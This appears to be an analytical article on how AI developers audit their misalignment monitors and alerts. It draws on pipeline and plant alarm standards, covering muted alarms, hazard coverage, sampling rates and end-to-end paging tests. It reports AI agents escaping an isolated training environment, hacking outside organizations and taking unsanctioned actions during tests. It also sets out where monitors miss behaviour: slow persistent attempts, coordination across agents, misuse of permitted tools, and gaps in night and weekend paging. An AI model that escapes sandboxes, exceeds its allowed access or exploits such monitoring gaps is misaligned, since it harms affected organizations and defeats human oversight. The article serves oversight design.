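A real incident in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model got onto the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune, and resumed on October 1.

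In June and July, by contrast, 23 days passed between the first alert and the discovery of what the agents had done. The September case shows that the system can work on live activity and that OpenAI will accept a long interruption, at least after a confirmed escape and a public scandal. It doesn't show how often the monitors miss an escape, and any average detection time OpenAI reports will leave out the escapes it never detected.

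RBC-Ukraine reports that outside analysts from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. This was a harder test than the replay because the testers could look for failures the designers had not anticipated.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers have disclosed similar incidents with much less detail about their alerts. In July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Meta disclosed that a model under development had broken into another party's system, which it attributed to a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *When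 AI agents slip the leash*, from The Indian Express, lists Google among the developers that have admitted such behavior.

These accounts describe what the models did, but not the sequence of alerts, who examined them, or why anyone decided to continue. Anthropic's postmortem of its three bugs in 2025 gives a dated sequence of signals and mistaken diagnoses, but the signals were mostly complaints about poor answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's staff dismissed alerts more readily than staff at other developers, and OpenAI may look worse simply because it published more.

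Government testing offers a partial check on the companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show that such behavior occurs outside the developers' own evaluations, but they don't measure how well staff handled alerts.

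Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss behaviors such as slow, persistent attempts, coordination visible only across several agents, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. The last two were central to the Hugging Face incident. Arora also argues that a monitor should treat it as a warning when an agent is denied access and then tries another way. A persistent agent may do this constantly, so such a rule could easily produce a standing alarm.

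### Alerts that staff correctly dismissed

OpenAI doesn't report how many other alerts its staff traced to cyber evaluations before June 27. That number matters, as it does for Enbridge's column-separation alarms, because the decision to let the run continue looks more reasonable if staff had correctly dismissed 200 such alerts that year than if they had dismissed two.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, which is the closest available figure for the total. That figure covers a different activity, though, and doesn't show how many alerts staff dismissed without finding a real problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehavior and that findings from its researchers' use may not apply to other settings.

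In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing misaligned behavior and published six reports covering the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told NPR that the process remains internal, although he considered it a step in the right direction. A company that selects its own cases may leave out embarrassing ones or publish mostly dramatic ones, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

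Finding the missed cases afterwards is expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about possible unauthorized activity by its agents, and that its review of past data costs over $500,000 a day. The review can find only activity that left a trace in that data.

A developer that follows the 30-minute rule will already have some of the missing figures, because each highest-priority alert should end with responders either finding it false or ordering a pause. The developer could publish how many alerts ended each way and how many cleared alerts it later had to reopen. These counts would probably help an attacker little, and they would show whether responders ever decide they are unsure.

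## Auditing standing and suppressed alarms across many monitors

Counting how alerts ended covers only the alerts that somebody examined. A developer with hundreds of monitors will also have alarms that an engineer shelved months ago and keeps re-shelving, and alarm limits that somebody raised without telling anyone. To find these, the developer needs a register of every monitor that is in alarm, muted or recently changed. Someone who doesn't own the monitors should read it regularly.

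### What the register records

Plant software already keeps part of such a register. As Siemens describes ISA-18.2, a system that supports shelving must display a list of all shelved alarms and be able to list every alarm that is out of service. When staff take an alarm out of service, they must document the reason, any interim alarms and the tests required before it returns.

An AI team needs a few more fields. The table shows an entry for the worked example on day 8, a week after the model update raised the count from 400 to 900 flags a day.

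| Field | Entry on day 8 |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Daily flag count, limit 480 |
| Hazards covered | Cyber misuse, fraud |
| State | Active and acknowledged; re-alerts above 990 |
| Original start | Day 1 |
| Stated cause | The model update |
| Evidence for the cause | Change log only; no replay yet |
| Owner | A named engineer |
| Expiry | Day 10 |
| Renewals | One, on day 3 |
| Substitute coverage | A person reads 48 flagged conversations a day |
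| Changes to limit, baseline or classifier | None |

The cause and the evidence have separate fields so that an auditor can search for alarms whose explanation nobody has tested. In this entry, the explanation rests on a coincidence of dates. The original start time also needs its own field, because some alarm software overwrites the start time whenever an alarm repeats. Without the number of renewals, an alarm shelved for a week twelve times in a row looks like one that has been off for a few days.

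The substitute must be specific enough for the auditor to check. "Other monitors cover this" is not enough, because those monitors may be muted too. At Texas City, the backup for the first level alarm was broken.

### Changes that leave no silence

Recalibrations and resets belong in the register because they can hide as much as a silence can, and they don't expire. If the team raises the limit from 480 to 1,020, the alarm clears and drops off every list of active or shelved alarms, and the new limit stays until somebody changes it.

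A large enough change to an alarm's limit amounts to switching the alarm off. Siemens gives the example of a limit changed from 10.0 to 99.99. If the measurement is a percentage, that alarm will hardly ever fire, but the display will show it as normal. Siemens recommends that software record the old and new values of each change, the time, and who made it. For an AI monitor, the register should also record which days of data the team used to choose the new limit. After a reset, it should include the dates of the learning period, because any incident during those days becomes part of the baseline.

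A new classifier needs an entry even if nobody changes the limit, because the 480 now applies to a different measurement. The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2018), requires technicians who calibrate or replace an instrument to verify the related safety alarm limits and descriptions before the job counts as complete. An AI developer could similarly keep a classifier release open until someone has checked every limit that depends on the classifier.

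PHMSA also says that controllers may adjust alarms that warn of an approaching problem, but should not be able to change alarms that mark the absolute maximum or minimum for a process. In the worked example, the engineer on call could adjust the re-alert limit of 990 but not the ceiling of 1,200.

If the old configuration files still exist, an auditor can find past changes to alarm limits by running current data against the limits from a year ago and counting how many monitors would be in alarm. This also reveals changes that nobody entered in the register. A high count doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because most of the limits probably moved for good reasons.

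### Targets for standing alarms

ISA-18.2's target, according to Siemens, is fewer than five standing alarms a day, measured over at least 30 days, with a plan for dealing with them. The metrics Siemens reproduces include no target for shelved alarms. Shelving removes an alarm from the active list, so a control room with twelve standing alarms could meet the target by shelving eight. An AI team that adopts the target should therefore count a shelved alarm as standing if its condition still holds.

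PHMSA has not set a maximum number of alarms because, it says, every pipeline system is different. It refers operators to ISA-18.2 and to EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering equipment users. It does not let operators justify a controller's workload only by saying that it has been the same for years. By the same reasoning, a team cannot justify having thirty muted monitors only by saying that they have been muted for years.

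Some standing alarms are easy to remove. Siemens reports that in many control rooms, more than half of standing alarms come from motors that are not running, such as those in pumps and fans. One rule that suppresses an alarm when its motor is off would clear most of these. Likewise, if nine of an AI developer's fourteen standing alarms began on the day of a model release, the team should look for one cause before treating them as nine problems.

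Most of the evidence that such cleanups work concerns the number of alarms. Siemens, which sells alarm software, cites a study by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium in which short time delays, combined with other changes to alarm settings, cut the alarm load on operators by 45–90%. This doesn't establish that operators caught more real problems, since muting alarms at random would also reduce the load. An audit that reports only a lower alarm count therefore can't show that the system improved.

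### The monthly check on US pipelines

US pipeline operators have a legal duty to look for muted alarms. The rule for oil and other hazardous liquids, 49 CFR 195.446, appears in eCFR's *Control room management*, and 49 CFR 192.631 imposes the same duty for gas. At least once each calendar month, operators must identify safety-related points in any of these conditions:

- The control system has stopped reading the instrument, which operators call "off scan".
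- Someone has inhibited the point's alarms.
- The point has generated false alarms.
- Someone has entered a value by hand in place of the measurement, for longer than the maintenance or operating task required.

All four have equivalents in AI monitoring. For example, a monitor may stop receiving traffic after engineers change the logging system. The hand-entered value is the easiest to overlook, because a dashboard that shows the same stored count of 412 flags every day will look healthy and never go into alarm.

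The rule sets a maximum interval of 15 months for yearly duties but no maximum for the monthly one, so an operator could check on June 1 and again on July 31, 60 days later. If staff looked only at the current state of each point, they would miss an alarm that someone inhibited on June 2 and restored on July 30. A monthly look at the current state has only about a 23% chance of finding a particular seven-day silence. An AI team should therefore audit the log of everything that happened during the month, as well as the current list.

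Once a muted alarm is found, PHMSA expects operators to find out why it isn't working and return it to service promptly. They should keep an itemized list of deficiencies with the date of discovery, the corrective action, the completion date and the basis for the schedule. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's pipelines, similarly says in its slides that the monthly analysis should include a process for correcting alarms and returning them to service.

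The rule doesn't limit how many alarms an operator may inhibit, or for how long. It relies on operators to correct what they find and on inspectors to read the records. It dates from December 2009, seven months before the Marshall rupture. But operators had until August 2012 to put the alarm requirements into practice, so the rupture isn't evidence about whether the monthly check works.

### Hazards with no working alarm

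The number of muted monitors is the easiest figure to take from the register, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer tracks 20 hazards with 40 monitors, two for each hazard. In March, six monitors are muted, each on a different hazard, so every hazard still has at least one working alarm. In April, only two are muted, but they are the two that cover cyber misuse, so the developer has no working alarm for that hazard even though the count has fallen by two thirds.

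If the developer muted two monitors at random, the chance that both covered the same hazard would be about 2.6%. If it muted six, the chance that at least one hazard had lost both of its monitors would be about 35%. In practice the chances are probably higher, because monitors for the same hazard often share a classifier, and the same engineer may mute both on the same afternoon.

The developer should instead count the hazards that have no working alarm. An alarm works, in this sense, if a new incident would cause it to notify a person in time to act. Many monitors fail this test although nobody has muted them:

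| State of the monitor | Appears in a count of muted monitors | Would notify someone of a new incident |
|---|---|---|
| Shelved | Yes | Not until the shelving ends |
| Active and acknowledged, with no re-alert rule | No | No |
| Learning a new baseline | No | Not until the learning period ends |
| Recalibrated from 480 to 1,020 | No | Only if the incident is large |
| Recording, but with paging off | No | Only if somebody looks at the dashboard |
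| Paging in working hours only | No | For about a quarter of the week |

The last two rows describe current practice at OpenAI, which says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for everything its misalignment monitors cover. Alerts from training its most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Most other traffic triggers pages only during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of its coding agent. With a 40-hour week, an alert on a Friday evening could wait more than 60 hours. The attack on Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday and came out of evaluations, for which pages would go out only during working hours. The automatic pause that OpenAI is developing for unanswered critical alerts would help most at night and on weekends.

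Monitoring of outside users' traffic has a different gap. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's external monitoring doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to the company's own reviewers. Where the software supports it, the monitor can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. An auditor would have to ask which customers have set this up, because a warning shown only to the user doesn't work as an alarm when the user is causing the harm.

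A count based on the list of monitors also omits hazards that no monitor covers. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began, so they would not have appeared in any list of muted monitors. The audit should therefore start with a list of hazards and the settings in which each could occur, then look for monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal settings that use tools. An auditor would want to know which settings remain unmonitored and which hazards could arise there.

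A running monitor may still miss some of the traffic it is meant to cover. METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. The loss was modest if the missing traffic was a random sample, but if it was concentrated in one kind of session, some hazards in those sessions may have gone entirely unmonitored.

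OpenAI describes its safeguards as layered, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. This is a good design, but it makes single failures easier to tolerate, and several can accumulate before anyone notices. One remedy is for the software to block muting of the last working alarm for a hazard until a second person has approved a substitute.

### Reading a sample of the muted stream

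The usual substitute is for someone to read a random sample of what the muted monitor flags. If the team reads each flagged conversation with probability $q$, and the reviewer recognizes a real incident with probability $s$, the chance of finding at least one of $n$ real incidents is

$$P = 1 - (1 - qs)^n.$$

The misuse campaign in the worked example adds 60 flags a day, bringing the total to 960. A 5% sample is 48 conversations, which one person can read in a morning. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the chance of finding the campaign on any given day is 95%. For a campaign of five flags a day, the chance is 23%.

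| Real incidents a day | Found in one day, perfect reviewer | Found in one day, reviewer recognizes half | Found in a week, perfect reviewer | Found in a week, reviewer recognizes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 78% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | Over 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 83% | 59% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 30% | 16% |

A 5% sample is therefore a reasonable substitute for an alarm on frequent, minor misuse but a poor one for rare, serious misuse. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of five incidents in a day, the team would have to read 45% of the flags. Dividing the flags by severity requires less reading. If 50 of the 960 are in the most serious category, the team can read all 50 and 5% of the rest, which comes to about 95 conversations a day.

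The columns for an imperfect reviewer are probably too optimistic because they treat each mistake as independent. A reviewer who doesn't know what a new kind of misuse looks like may miss every example of it, however many the sample contains. Two reviewers with different backgrounds would help more here than a larger sample.

Incidents can also cluster. If one agent causes all 60 in a single long session and the team samples whole sessions, the chance of drawing that session is 5%. Sampling individual actions avoids this problem, but an action may look harmless without the rest of its session, so the team can sample actions and give the reviewer the full session for each one.

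A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a reviewer reads 48 flags and finds no real incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 real incidents a day. After a week of clean samples, the upper limit falls to about nine a day.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI takes a random 5% sample of the activity that its first layer of monitoring did not flag. This sample can reveal incidents that the classifiers missed, whereas a sample of a muted stream can find only those that the classifier flagged, so a team with a muted monitor needs both.

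Sampling unflagged activity takes far more work. In the worked example, about 99,000 conversations a day go unflagged. Reading 5% of them, almost 5,000, would take people about 165 hours a day at two minutes each. OpenAI has AI models do the early readings. With a 5% sample, the chance that at least one of five unflagged incidents reaches a person is 23% if people read the whole sample. It falls to 17% if three automated stages come first and each passes on 90% of the real incidents it receives.

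### Testing whether a person gets the alert

A register can be complete and still be wrong about which alarms work. An end-to-end test checks this by sending a known event through the whole system and confirming that a person receives the alert. For the flag count in the worked example, the test could go like this:

1. An auditor sends invented conversations that the classifier should flag through the same route as users' requests. Only the auditor has the list that identifies them.
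2. The auditor checks that the classifier flags them and that the daily count rises.
3. The count crosses the limit, and the paging tool sends a message.
4. The person on call acknowledges the alert and describes what it was about.
5. The auditor records how long each step took and removes the invented flags from the data, so that they don't become part of a later baseline.

If the alarm is already active, step 3 fails because there is no new alert. This failure is correct, and the register should then show that the monitor is not a working alarm.

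A test result should state the size of incident that the test imitates, because a limit of 1,020 rarely catches an extra 60 flags a day but almost always catches an extra 200. A team that injects 1,000 flags will pass every time and learn nothing about smaller incidents.

Many tests of monitors don't check whether an alert reaches a person. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. These tests are a good way to find out whether a monitor recognizes misbehavior, but they don't show whether anyone would receive the alert. Help Net Security reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which a monitor kept recording but its alerts no longer reached staff. A check that the monitor is still producing records would pass in such a case.

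The pipeline rules offer a close legal model for auditing alarms. The eCFR requires operators to compare control room displays with field equipment whenever they add or move equipment or make other changes that affect safety, and to test backup control systems every year. PHMSA expects staff to check points that controllers already use on the same day the check becomes necessary, and new points before controllers start to rely on them. An annual test of the plan for running a pipeline by hand must confirm that enough people are available to carry it out and can reach their places in time.

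Tests on a fixed schedule leave a fault undetected for half the interval on average, which is six months for a yearly test and two weeks for a monthly one. Automatic tests that stop at the paging tool can run every day because they don't disturb anyone. Tests that reach a person have to be less frequent, and some should run at night or on a weekend if the alarm is listed in the register as working then.

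It is harder to decide whether to warn staff beforehand. PHMSA counts an alarm from a test as a false alarm if the controller didn't know about the test, which favors telling people. But an engineer who expects a page at 2 p.m. will be looking for it, so the test measures little more than whether the message arrives. A compromise is to tell staff that a test will happen sometime that month, and to identify it as a test as soon as they respond.

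Testing each of the developer's 20 hazards monthly would add 20 pages a month, which could easily exceed the number of real pages. The team can reduce this by counting real alerts as tests. PHMSA lets operators count an actual failure as a test of the backup system if their records show that the failure exercised a representative sample of functions. An AI team could likewise skip the monthly test for any alarm that a real incident has recently set off and a person has acknowledged.
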